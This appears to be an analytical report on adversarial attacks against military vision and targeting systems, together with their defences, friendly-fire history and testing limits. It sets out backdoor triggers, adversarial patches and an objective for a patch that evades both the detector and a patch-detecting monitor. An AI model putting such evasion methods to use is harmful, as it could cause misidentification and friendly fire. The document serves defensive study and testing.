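Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable and that a strong attack needs control of the training. They consider such control realistic because many organisations outsource training or start from a model that someone else has trained. But they count an attack as a failure if the correct label remains alongside the false one, and an attacker who wants friendly fire might not. If a weapon attacks anything in a box labelled "launcher", a second box labelled "truck" won't protect the vehicle. Poisoned data alone could then be enough, unless the software compares overlapping boxes or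 an operator notices the contradiction.

The trigger still has to be on the friendly vehicle. *CIS-BA* (2025) points out that digital triggers are of limited use in the real world because someone has to edit the image, and that other researchers have used a T-shirt as a physical trigger. Dunnett and colleagues cite work that used an ordinary basketball. An enemy might therefore choose a trigger that friendly vehicles already carry, such as a standard marking, without ever touching the vehicles, though none of these studies tested this.

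A common trigger is also easier for the army to discover. If a share $s$ of friendly vehicles carries it, the chance that a test with $N$ randomly chosen pictures of friendly vehicles includes no trigger is

$$(1-s)^N$$

If 1 percent of vehicles carried the trigger, a test of 200 pictures would miss it 13 percent of the time, but if 10 percent carried it, the test would practically never miss it. A backdoor that threatened a large part of the army would therefore probably cause errors in testing, but only if the test included friendly vehicles with their current markings.

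Proposals for military use go beyond what the experiments have shown. The Forge's *Understanding Adversarial AI*, for example, suggests that poisoning could impair a sonar model's ability to tell friendly ships from hostile ones. The concern is reasonable for a model trained on data of uncertain origin, but the suggestion isn't evidence that anyone has done this.

### Entering the image feed

An intruder in the network can alter images without touching the vehicle or the training data. The GeoThreat experiments showed that faint changes to stored satellite images can make a model describe a scene the attacker chooses. Chen cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers overlaid perturbations on radar images and made networks identify tanks and other military units as false objects. This experiment again involved hiding military objects, but the same access would let an intruder try the reverse.

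*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on the law of war, distinguishes fooling a weapon's classifier from taking control of the weapon and redirecting it, possibly against its own side. An intruder with enough access to take control has little reason to compute a perturbation that produces a false label. Faint perturbations are more useful against an intelligence system, where the intruder can alter pictures but can't control a weapon.

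### Errors without an attacker

In the remaining route, the system misidentifies a target without any action by the enemy. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video demonstration by a military sensor company. An executive said that the company's targeting algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

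A friendly vehicle can be in danger even when the detector is right. Detectors usually learn to recognize types of object, and both sides in a war may use the same type. Russia and Ukraine both have T-72 tanks. A detector could correctly label a Ukrainian tank "T-72", and a Ukrainian weapon programmed to attack every T-72 would then attack it. Better recognition of vehicle types wouldn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the rule that treats every vehicle of a certain type as an enemy.

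### How forces tell friend from enemy

Armed forces don't rely on appearance alone. They use procedures and devices, together called combat identification, to distinguish friends from enemies and civilians. Aircraft and warships, for example, carry transponders. When a radar sends a coded radio signal, a friendly transponder that recognises the code replies automatically. This system is called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), but it only identifies friends. A missing reply may mean an enemy, a broken transponder, the wrong code or a blocked signal, so it shouldn't be enough on its own to change a target's label from "unknown" to "hostile".

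Position reports provide a different check. A vehicle or aircraft calculates its position, usually from satellite navigation, and sends it over a data network. Other units then see the sender as a friendly symbol on a map. American ships and fighters exchange these reports through a network called Link 16. A report that is only 30 seconds old can be misleading, since a truck at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 400 metres in that time.

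Painted symbols, coloured panels and strips of tape don't depend on a radio, but the camera has to record them. A low-flying drone may record a metre-wide panel clearly unless mud or snow hides it, while a satellite records it as only a few pixels.

Jamming fills a radio channel with noise, which can block transponder replies, position reports, satellite navigation and the operator's link to a drone. It doesn't affect the camera, which is one reason armies want drones that can finish an attack without a link. Such a drone can still use information stored before launch, such as a map or the boundary of the area where it may attack. But if friendly troops have since moved into that area, the camera may be the only way left to recognise them.

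### How many marked vehicles are friendly

A low error rate can still put many friendly vehicles on a target list. Suppose that an area contains $F = 950$ friendly vehicles and $E = 50$ enemy ones. The detector marks a share $d = 90$ percent of the enemy vehicles as hostile, but also a share $f = 2$ percent of the friendly ones. The friendly share of all marked vehicles is

$$\frac{F f}{F f + E d} = \frac{950 \times 0.02}{950 \times 0.02 + 50 \times 0.90} = \frac{19}{64} \approx 30\%$$

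The detector correctly classifies about 98 percent of the friendly vehicles, yet almost a third of the vehicles it marks as hostile are friendly, because friendly vehicles far outnumber enemy ones. If the false-hostile rate rises to 20 percent, the detector marks 190 friendly vehicles and the same 45 enemy ones, so 81 percent of the 235 marked vehicles are friendly. For friendly vehicles to make up only 5 percent of those marked, the false-hostile rate would have to be about 0.25 percent.

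These rates are illustrative, and the mix of vehicles affects the result as much as the detector does. If the numbers are reversed, with 950 enemy vehicles and 50 friendly ones, the original detector marks 855 enemy vehicles and one friendly vehicle as hostile. An army that sends autonomous weapons only deep behind enemy lines is much closer to this second case. The danger is greater near a moving front, or wherever the two sides are mixed.

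A rise from 2 to 20 percent is also more likely to come from a change in conditions than from an attack. Snow or a new sensor can affect the pictures of all 950 friendly vehicles, while a pattern painted on a road affects only those that drive over it. If 20 friendly trucks cross the pattern and it makes the detector mark half of them as hostile, the total rises from 19 to about 29. That is a serious result for a small amount of paint, but much less than the 190 vehicles marked at a 20 percent rate. A backdoor with a common trigger could do more harm, because it would affect every vehicle that carries the trigger.

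Other means of identification can remove most of the false marks. If position reports clear 90 percent of the friendly vehicles, and they fail independently of the camera, about 2 of the original 19 remain on the target list. The list then has 47 vehicles, about 4 percent of them friendly. Jamming the reports puts all 19 back on the list without changing anything in the image. If snow has also raised the false-hostile rate to 20 percent when the jamming occurs, the list contains 190 friendly vehicles.

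An enemy might copy friendly markings so that the weapon spares its vehicles. Suppose, in the same example, that 900 of the 950 friendly vehicles carry a visible panel and the weapon spares every vehicle that has one. At the original 2 percent rate, the weapon would mark only one of the 50 friendly vehicles without a panel as hostile. If the enemy then puts the same panel on 40 of its 50 vehicles, the weapon will spare those too. The army can keep the rule and miss most enemy vehicles, or drop it and again mark 19 friendly vehicles as hostile.

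An opponent can copy an army's panels without knowing anything about the model, though the law of war restricts some uses of an enemy's markings. The closest experiment was done in conditions far from those of a battlefield. Popular Science describes a recognition program that identified an apple as an iPod after researchers stuck a paper label with that word on it. The label was simple and designed without any computation, yet it changed the program's answer. Testing a classifier can't show whether copied panels would lead an army to abandon its own, because that depends on its commanders.

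### When every drone makes the same mistake

Errors do more harm when they happen together. Suppose 100 drones pass over one friendly truck, and each has a 2 percent chance of marking it as hostile. If their errors are independent, about two drones will mark it, and the chance that all 100 do is practically zero. If all 100 run the same model on nearly the same picture, there is a 2 percent chance that they all mark the truck and a 98 percent chance that none of them does.

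The average is two drones in both cases, so a test that reports only the average error rate can't distinguish them. The difference is in how widely the results vary. For $n$ drones with error rate $p$, where any two drones' errors have a correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number of wrong drones is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

It is 1.4 drones when the errors are independent and 14 when the drones always fail together.

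This also affects how much protection an army gains by requiring two drones to mark a vehicle before either attacks. If each drone is wrong about the truck 2 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong 0.04 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.02), or once in 2,500 cases. If they share every error, both would be wrong once in 50 cases, and the second drone would add no protection.

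Real drones would fall in between. They approach from different angles, and the wrong label may disappear when the view changes. An army could also train separate models for different drones, but this would probably help more against errors engineered by an attacker than against ordinary ones. In Nakkiran's experiment, a standard attack succeeded just over half as often on a freshly trained copy of the network as on the original. But in Alcorn and colleagues' computer-generated pictures, nearly every unusual pose that fooled one classifier also fooled two others. Two models trained without pictures of snow may both fail in snow, even if their weights are very different.

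### Friendly fire on record

The Patriot air-defence system caused the best-known losses of this kind without using a neural network. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. In April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) cites both cases as precedents for a more recent loss.

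Patriot's software sorted radar tracks by programmed rules about how a target flew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Tornado's flight path matched the very broad rules for a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no valid transponder reply. The crew believed they were under attack and fired. As in the calculation with jamming, the automatic label was wrong and the check that should have caught the error was missing. But investigators could read Patriot's rules and see which ones the Tornado had matched, which would be harder with a neural network's weights.

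People also make such errors without an automatic label. Up in the Sky also mentions the two American Black Hawk helicopters that American F-15s shot down over Iraq in 1994, after the fighter pilots had flown past to identify them by eye. A fair judgement of machine vision would compare its false-hostile rate with that of people under the same conditions, not with zero.

In the most thoroughly documented recent case, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, but that missile fell into the water, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A Business Insider report reposted by Ubiratã Online says the crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and also targeted a third friendly aircraft,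 but didn't fire at it.

The Navy's investigation found that the IFF system and Link 16 had been failing for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre and didn't know about the IFF fault. The returning jets appeared on the crew's screens as unknown, although "multiple data points" should have identified them as friendly. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning the crew didn't challenge the mistake strongly enough.

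Automation played a part because the crew depended on devices that identify friendly forces automatically. But the published accounts describe failed equipment and human decisions, not a vision model that produced a wrong label. Ordinary faults were enough to make the devices fail without any jamming.

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. The evidence about the incident changed within days.

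*A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, in New Lines Magazine, treated the downing of three U.S. F-15Es as a warning about AI systems and considered a Kuwaiti Patriot battery the most likely cause. But people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted fighter. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while responding to activity in the air. Officials had not confirmed this account.

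*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that by September, Congressional Research Service data listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. This classification does not explain why they were shot down. If a pilot fired the missiles, the case is poor evidence for a warning about AI, unless the investigation finds that an automatic system had labelled the F-15Es as hostile.

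Even less is certain about an American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Raw Story's *US fighter jet crash takes humiliating turn* (2026) relays early findings that friendly fire probably brought it down. The Yeshiva World's *FRIENDLY FIRE* (2026) reports that another American fighter apparently shot it down, and not an Iranian missile, as first assessed. Both reports appeared within days of the crash, and neither establishes that automation played a role.

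All these recent cases involve American aircraft, so they are a poor sample of friendly fire, especially of losses on the ground. Still, there appears to be no public case anywhere of an adversarial example causing friendly fire. Alhajjar, whose scenario of misidentified friendly vehicles did much to spread the warning, cites none.

The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring. Few weapons choose their own targets so far, armies keep many investigations secret, and investigators can't tell from a wrong label alone what caused it. To prove an attack, they would need the picture the weapon recorded and the exact version of its model. They would then have to find the suspected pattern or trigger and show that the model gives the right label without it. A small drone that explodes on its target will usually destroy its copy of the model, and also the picture unless it has already transmitted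 it.

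## Defences and what testing can establish

An army can harden a detector, look for suspicious patterns in the images it receives, or check its output against other sensors. Each defence works against particular changes to the input, and most make the system slower or less accurate on ordinary images.

### Training on altered pictures

Adversarial training first alters each training picture to make the loss as high as possible, then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered picture:

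$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The symbols are the same as in the one-step attack, and $\delta$ is a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker's problem is to find the maximum inside the brackets, which the training program usually approximates with the repeated gradient attack. If that attack takes ten steps, each weight update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

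This defence has no guarantee, because the repeated attack may not find the worst perturbation. It also prepares the network only for the kinds of changes used in training. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 grey levels across the whole image has not been trained to handle a poster that completely changes a few hundred pixels.

*RobustBench*, a public benchmark for such defences, has evaluated more than 120 models. Its main score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly after each one is attacked. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the ranking for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. In this test, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. The leading network, from 2023, labelled 93.27 percent of the unaltered pictures correctly and 71.07 percent of the attacked ones.

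Later networks have probably beaten that score, but it shows how far years of work had brought the field on an easy task. The leading network misclassified about 7% of pictures without an attack and 29% with one, while an undefended network usually misclassifies nearly all of them under such an attack. The leading network was trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, more than 800 times the number of pictures in CIFAR-10. An army with a few hundred pictures of an enemy launcher could also generate synthetic ones, but the detector might then learn peculiarities of the image generator.

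Adversarial training can also increase ordinary errors, as Ford and colleagues found for images with heavy fog or altered contrast. An army that encounters fog more often than computed perturbations could end up worse off.

### Attackers who know the defence

Some defences stop the usual attacks without removing the errors those attacks exploit. Suppose software rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack can't tell which way to change the pixels. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, then make changes large enough to alter the rounded values.

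RobustBench excludes defences that merely make gradients useless. It tests the others with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. In a large study, AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original paper had reported for almost every defence.

Designers can tune a defence to withstand a fixed set of attacks but no others, so *RobustBench* invites outsiders to design attacks against particular defences. The ranking lists the best known robust accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure and flags results that may be unreliable. According to its software page, RobustBench will also add better attacks when somebody finds them. Stronger attacks can only lower a score of 71 percent, so every such score is an upper limit on the network's robustness.

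Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried two simple defences that depend on secrecy. In one, the defender splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part and keeps the spare models in reserve. If the enemy steals the weights of the model in use, the defender replaces it with a spare. But each model is trained on fewer images. Under a black-box attack, three models trained on a third of the data each were right 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all of it. The researchers recommend this defence only when theft of the weights is very likely.

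The other defence scrambles the pixels in a secret way before the model processes them. This made the attacks much less effective however much the attacker knew about the model, but it also decreased accuracy by 20 percent. The protection depends on keeping the scrambling secret, because attackers who know the new order of the pixels can include it in the gradient calculation. Zhang and colleagues left the study of such attacks to other researchers.

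### Guarantees and how far they reach

Certified defences provide a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the label of a particular picture, whatever attack someone invents later. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to each one, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most common label. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would come out as "truck", and $p$ is above one half, the label can't change as long as the length of the perturbation stays below

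$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance from an image to an ordinary network's nearest error. If the network instead classifies the image by a vote over noisy copies of it, the formula gives a distance within which no attack can succeed.

The distance is short in practice. If the noise has a width of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99 percent of the copies are classified as "truck", then $R$ is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a perturbation of that length changes each value by only 0.4 of a grey level. Changing a single pixel from black to white produces a perturbation of length $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee, and a printed patch is much further outside it.

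More computing increases the distance only a little. The software has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. If all of 3,000 copies come out as "truck", $p$ is at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence, which gives a distance of 0.77. If all of 100,000 copies do, the distance rises only to about 1.0. An analyst might accept 3,000 runs for an important satellite picture, but a drone recording 30 frames a second would need 90,000 runs a second to test every frame the same way.

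Adding more noise would extend the guarantee that randomised smoothing provides, but it would also obscure small objects, such as a tank that is 14 pixels long. The proof shows only that the label is stable, so if most noisy copies of a friendly truck are classified as "launcher", the method certifies "launcher".

A different kind of vote gives a guarantee against patches. The classifier labels the picture many times, each time seeing only a narrow vertical band with the rest blanked out, and the most common label wins. A picture 224 pixels wide has 224 such bands, one starting at each column, with the last ones wrapping around the edge. If the bands and the patch are each 20 pixels wide, the patch overlaps 39 bands. Suppose the classifier labels 160 bands "truck" and 60 "launcher". If an attacker's patch changes all 39 affected votes from "truck" to "launcher", "truck" still wins by 121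 to 99.

This result holds for any pattern the attacker prints. It fails if the patch is wider than the designers assumed, or if the attacker uses two patches some distance apart, because together they can affect 78 votes. The classifier also has to recognise a truck from narrow strips, so it will make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Both methods produce one label for a whole picture, while a detector produces many boxes, so a useful guarantee is harder to define for a detector.

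### Looking for the patch

Software can also search for the patch itself. Van Etten trained a detector to do this, and because it found nearly every patch, he concluded that such patches are not much of a concern.

That conclusion applies to patterns the defender already has. An attacker who knows about the second detector can compute a patch that keeps both scores low:

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\max S(t(x,P)) + \lambda \max Q(t(x,P))\right]$$

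Here $S$ is the set of scores that the vehicle detector gives to its boxes, $Q$ is the set of scores from the patch detector, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to $Q$. The added requirement probably makes the patch less effective, as happened when Adhikari and colleagues limited their small patch to duller colours. The size of this effect is an open question, and Van Etten left stealthy patches to later work.

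Patch detection offers no guarantees, but its false alarms create little enough work for analysts that it is practical to use. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 contains a patch and that the software wrongly flags one clean picture in 1,000. It then raises about ten false alarms for every real patch, but analysts only have to look at about 11 pictures out of 10,000.

It also shows the army that somebody is attacking its detectors. Zhang and colleagues compare the situation with radar and radio jamming in the Second World War, when the side that reacted faster gained the advantage. They estimate that an army would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to install a software update and weeks to train its people. The time needed to notice the attack depends on luck and on how often someone checks the output.

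They add that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. This is too optimistic, since an attacker can compute a new pattern for the retrained model. Attacks that hide something are also harder to discover, since they raise no alert.

### A vehicle that reappears every 3.3 seconds

Video gives a detector many chances to find a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues argue that this defeats even an excellent attack. Suppose that a patch hides a moving vehicle in 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still identifies the vehicle on average once every

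$$\frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

They think that is enough for a clever program to build an accurate track. In an endnote, they say they assumed 30 frames a second and uncorrelated errors for this figure. The 99 percent is hypothetical and very generous to the attacker, since the patches they printed themselves had little effect in the desert.

Even under these assumptions, 3.3 seconds is an average. The chance that the detector misses the vehicle in all 100 frames in that period is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. The defender has to wait about 10 seconds for a 95 percent chance of at least one detection.

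The assumption of uncorrelated errors is the weak point. Between two frames, a truck at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than half a metre and the camera angle hardly changes. The two pictures are almost identical, so a patch that works in one will very probably work in the next. Suppose that the result stays the same for $b$ frames at a time. The average wait is then roughly

$$\frac{b}{30 \times 0.01} \text{ seconds}$$

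If the result changes only once a second, $b$ is 30 and the wait is 100 seconds, in which time the truck travels 1.4 kilometres. The patch still hides the truck in exactly 99 percent of frames.

The success rate may also depend on the viewpoint. A patch that always works from 99 of 100 directions and never from the other one also averages 99 percent. A drone that follows the truck from one of those 99 directions will never detect it, but one that circles the truck will detect it on every lap. The defender can therefore make Zhang and colleagues' assumption more realistic by moving the camera.

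Tracking software must also accept these rare detections, and many systems ignore a label that appears in only one frame because it is often a false alarm. If the errors were independent from frame to frame, two detections in a row would occur about once every five and a half minutes. Correlated errors help the defender here, because a patch that stops working at one angle will probably keep failing long enough for the software to establish a track.

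The same arithmetic applies to false labels. If a detector marks a friendly truck as hostile in 1 percent of frames and its errors are independent, that label appears about every 3.3 seconds. A weapon that acted on a single frame would soon attack the truck. Software that treats every brief detection as real is better at finding hidden enemies but more dangerous to friendly troops.

Zhang and colleagues are right that hiding a vehicle in most frames is different from hiding it for a long time, but their figure of 3.3 seconds comes from an assumption. Measuring every gap between detections in video of patched vehicles, filmed from a moving drone, would give the real figure.

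### Several scales and several sensors

A patch's effect depends on its size in the image, which a defender can exploit without moving the camera. Zhang and colleagues recommend enlarging and shrinking each image, running a separate model at each scale and combining the results. If that takes too much computing, they suggest using a single model that can recognise targets at the smallest possible size, which would force the attacker to make the patch impractically large.

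This is plausible, because in one of RAND's satellite pictures a patch stopped working when the picture shrank by about a tenth. But an attacker who expects several scales will compute a patch for all of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing the combined defence.

They consider combining different kinds of sensor more promising. A printed patch on a vehicle doesn't fool a radar, and retraining can make the radar's own detector less vulnerable to reflectors. How much the army gains depends on the rule for combining the results. Suppose three sensors, one of them a camera, each find 80 percent of enemy vehicles and wrongly mark 2 percent of harmless objects as enemy vehicles, with independent errors. An attack then makes the camera miss 90 percent of the enemy vehicles.

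| Rule for reporting a target | Enemy vehicles missed, no attack | Enemy vehicles missed, camera attacked | Harmless objects marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor is enough | 0.8% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10.4% | 32.8% | 0.12% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | 93.6% | 0.0008% |

An army worried about missing hidden tanks would choose the rule in the top row, where one sensor is enough to mark a target, but that rule marks about 50 times as many harmless objects as a majority vote does. It also makes it easier for an enemy to create a false target. An attacker who can make the camera report a launcher always succeeds under the one-sensor rule. Under a majority vote, the attack succeeds only if at least one of the other sensors makes the same mistake, which happens about 4 percent of the time in this example.

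These numbers get worse if the sensors fail together. Zhang and colleagues examined that danger by studying a civilian accident. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

According to American accident investigators, the car's software changed its classification of the woman at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the impact. After each change, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. When it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact.

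Zhang and colleagues conclude that a majority vote may not be enough, because two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the woman correctly. They recommend software that keeps a list of nearby objects and tries to match each new detection to one of them, whatever its current label.

The accident is better evidence for keeping such a list than against voting. The sensors had been detecting something in the road for more than five seconds before the collision. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, and the investigators reported that the changed system would have prevented the collision. A military tracker would have the same fault if it discarded a vehicle's earlier positions whenever the label switched between "truck" and "launcher".

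Nobody was trying to deceive the Uber car, so the case doesn't show how well sensor fusion works against an enemy. Zhang and colleagues say that current adversarial attacks affect only one kind of sensor at a time. That is a good reason to expect fusion to help against computed patterns, but not against a full-size metal dummy launcher, which can look real on camera and also return a strong radar echo.

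### Three thousand trials without a failure

Whatever defences an army chooses, it needs to know how often the system still fails. Suppose that testers run $n$ independent trials and observe no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The testers can rule out every rate for which that chance is below 5 percent, and the highest rate left is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

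If no failures occur in 3,000 trials, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1 percent. In the earlier example with 950 friendly vehicles and 50 enemy ones, the detector had to mark no more than about 0.25 percent of the friendly vehicles as hostile. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 1,200 trials, each with a different friendly vehicle and none producing a false "hostile".

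The trials have to be independent. Three thousand frames may come from a single 100-second video. If the frames within each second are nearly identical, the testers have only 100 trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 3 percent.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 pictures showed snow, the clean result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5 percent in snow. Running 3,000 trials for each condition quickly becomes impractical. The 2,625 pairs of disturbances in the benchmark that Ford and colleagues used would alone require almost 7.9 million trials.

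A failure rate measured on random pictures doesn't apply when an opponent can choose what the detector sees. Suppose that one in 100,000 pictures of a road contains a pattern of stains that makes the detector label any truck as a launcher. A test with 3,000 random pictures would miss the pattern 97 percent of the time. The testers would then report a failure rate below 0.1 percent, which would be correct for random pictures. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every road the army uses, and the same detector's failure rate in that battle could be close to 100 percent.

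### What a red team adds

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) follows the American standards institute NIST in defining a red team as a group with permission to imitate an opponent's attacks. A red team searches for the conditions in which the system fails, whereas random testing samples ordinary conditions. In the example with the stains, a red team could compute a pattern that makes the system fail instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance.

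A successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness. If a red team finds nothing, the result is much harder to interpret, because the team may have had too little time, skill or access. The $3/n$ bound doesn't apply, since the team's attempts aren't a random sample of what an enemy might try. Still, the failure of a well-equipped team that knew the defence is better evidence that the system would withstand an attacker than any number of tests on random pictures.

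Red teams can also attack parts of the system that a test of the model alone would miss. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the relevant DARPA programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work so far had been "overly focused on the model". He listed the surroundings, sensors, data links and training process as other places to attack.

### GARD and SABER

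An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), focused on the models themselves. It aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. Its researchers published tools for testing defences, including the Armory testbed and a collection of photographs of printed patches. They also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defences.

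Such tools let researchers compare defences on the same pictures, but they don't show what happens to a vehicle in the field. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, mentions the toolbox but states that American military red teams have no testing ground and no adequate tools for testing systems in operational conditions. The paper adds that there are no proper guidelines for certifying the teams.

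DARPA set up SABER to fill these gaps. *SABER* states that researchers usually test attacks under relatively controlled conditions and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. It concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". This is a reason to doubt any confident claim about whether such attacks threaten armies today.

The plan covers 24 months. After four months of preparation, a red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine attacking a drone, with four experiments in each period. The team can combine physical objects, computed perturbations, network intrusion and jamming. It tries to lower the ground vehicle's average autonomous speed across rough terrain and to make the drone's reconnaissance or strike missions fail.

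Bastian gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights $\theta$ add up to one. Suppose that the weights are equal, $T$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 0.4. An attack that slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour has a $P$ of 0.6 and an $R$ of 2. A better attack that slows it to 6 kilometres an hour raises $R$ to 2.5. The programme's target is for the last experiment in each period to reach a value 40 percent above the baseline.

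A higher $R$ doesn't necessarily mean more damage. In the same example, the red team could also reach 2.5 by preparing the original attack faster, with a $T$ of 0.2. For the drone, the presentation divides the mission failure rate under attack by the normal success rate, so a more damaging attack would lower the red team's score. Presumably DARPA means the success rate under attack.

SABER should nevertheless produce better evidence than the trials with parked cars and a Jeep. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team must consider effects on several sensors. That would test sensor fusion, which Zhang and colleagues recommended but did not test. DARPA will also vary how much information the team gets about the system, which will repeat RAND's experiment on secrecy, this time using real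 military machines.

Neither exercise measures how often a machine mistakes friends for enemies. A ground vehicle loses speed when it brakes for a rock that isn't there, but that reveals little about whether a weapon would mark a friendly truck as hostile. The strike missions are more relevant, provided DARPA reports attacks on the wrong object separately from missions in which the drone got lost.

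Results may take some time. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the development of physical attacks and take part in field tests. These announcements describe what the companies will do, and DARPA's documents set out aims and methods, but none of them reports how well an attack worked.

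### Accreditation of imagery models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has begun to accredit the AI models that search satellite pictures. It announced a pilot scheme, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, in September 2024 (NGA, 2024). According to DefenseScoop (2024), the agency wanted to set a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable such models are.

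NGA says accreditation evaluates the methodology and robustness of a programme's procedures for developing and testing its model. A careful assessor could catch many of the faults that make a test misleading, such as using 3,000 frames from one video or including only a handful of pictures with snow. But a sound procedure can still produce a model that fails in conditions nobody tested. The announcement names no accredited model and gives no maximum failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the standard is.

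NGA has since opened the process to industry. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a campaign that invites companies to have their computer vision models validated for national security work in 90 days. The fixed period helps NGA adopt commercial models quickly, but it also limits how long testers can search for weaknesses, and an enemy can keep searching after it ends.

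An accreditation can also go out of date, because retraining a detector may change its weak points. NGA would then have to test the new version or accept that the accreditation applies to a model its analysts no longer use.

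## Human review and the rules that depend on it

No test can cover every condition in which a detector fails, so armies count on people to catch the remaining errors. In his article for IEEE Spectrum, Danks also recommends keeping a person "in" the loop, approving each attack, or "on" the loop, watching the system and able to stop it. He writes that this person would "hopefully" notice that the turtle isn't a rifle, realise that someone is deceiving the model and guide the system back to sensible behaviour.

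In the experiments with altered photographs, people who had time to look generally still recognised the object, which supports the first step. The later steps depend on whether the reviewer opens the picture and is willing to overrule the software.

### Pictures that nobody checks

Danks makes an exception for surveillance. Sensors around the world collect far more data than people can review, including data that would inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. A person can still make that decision, but may have to base it on software output that nobody has checked.

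The software could show its evidence with each finding, but Danks doubts that this would be enough. Armies would have to give up models that can't explain their output, and might end up with less accurate ones. Some sensors process images on board and pass on only unusual items, so the original picture may no longer exist when an analyst wants to see it. Even if it does, the analyst may not have time to look at it in a crisis.

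An attacker can also target the explanation a classifier gives for its label. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes an experiment with a slightly altered picture of a truck. The classifier still labelled it a truck, but its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky in the background. An analyst who saw that explanation might reject a correct label.

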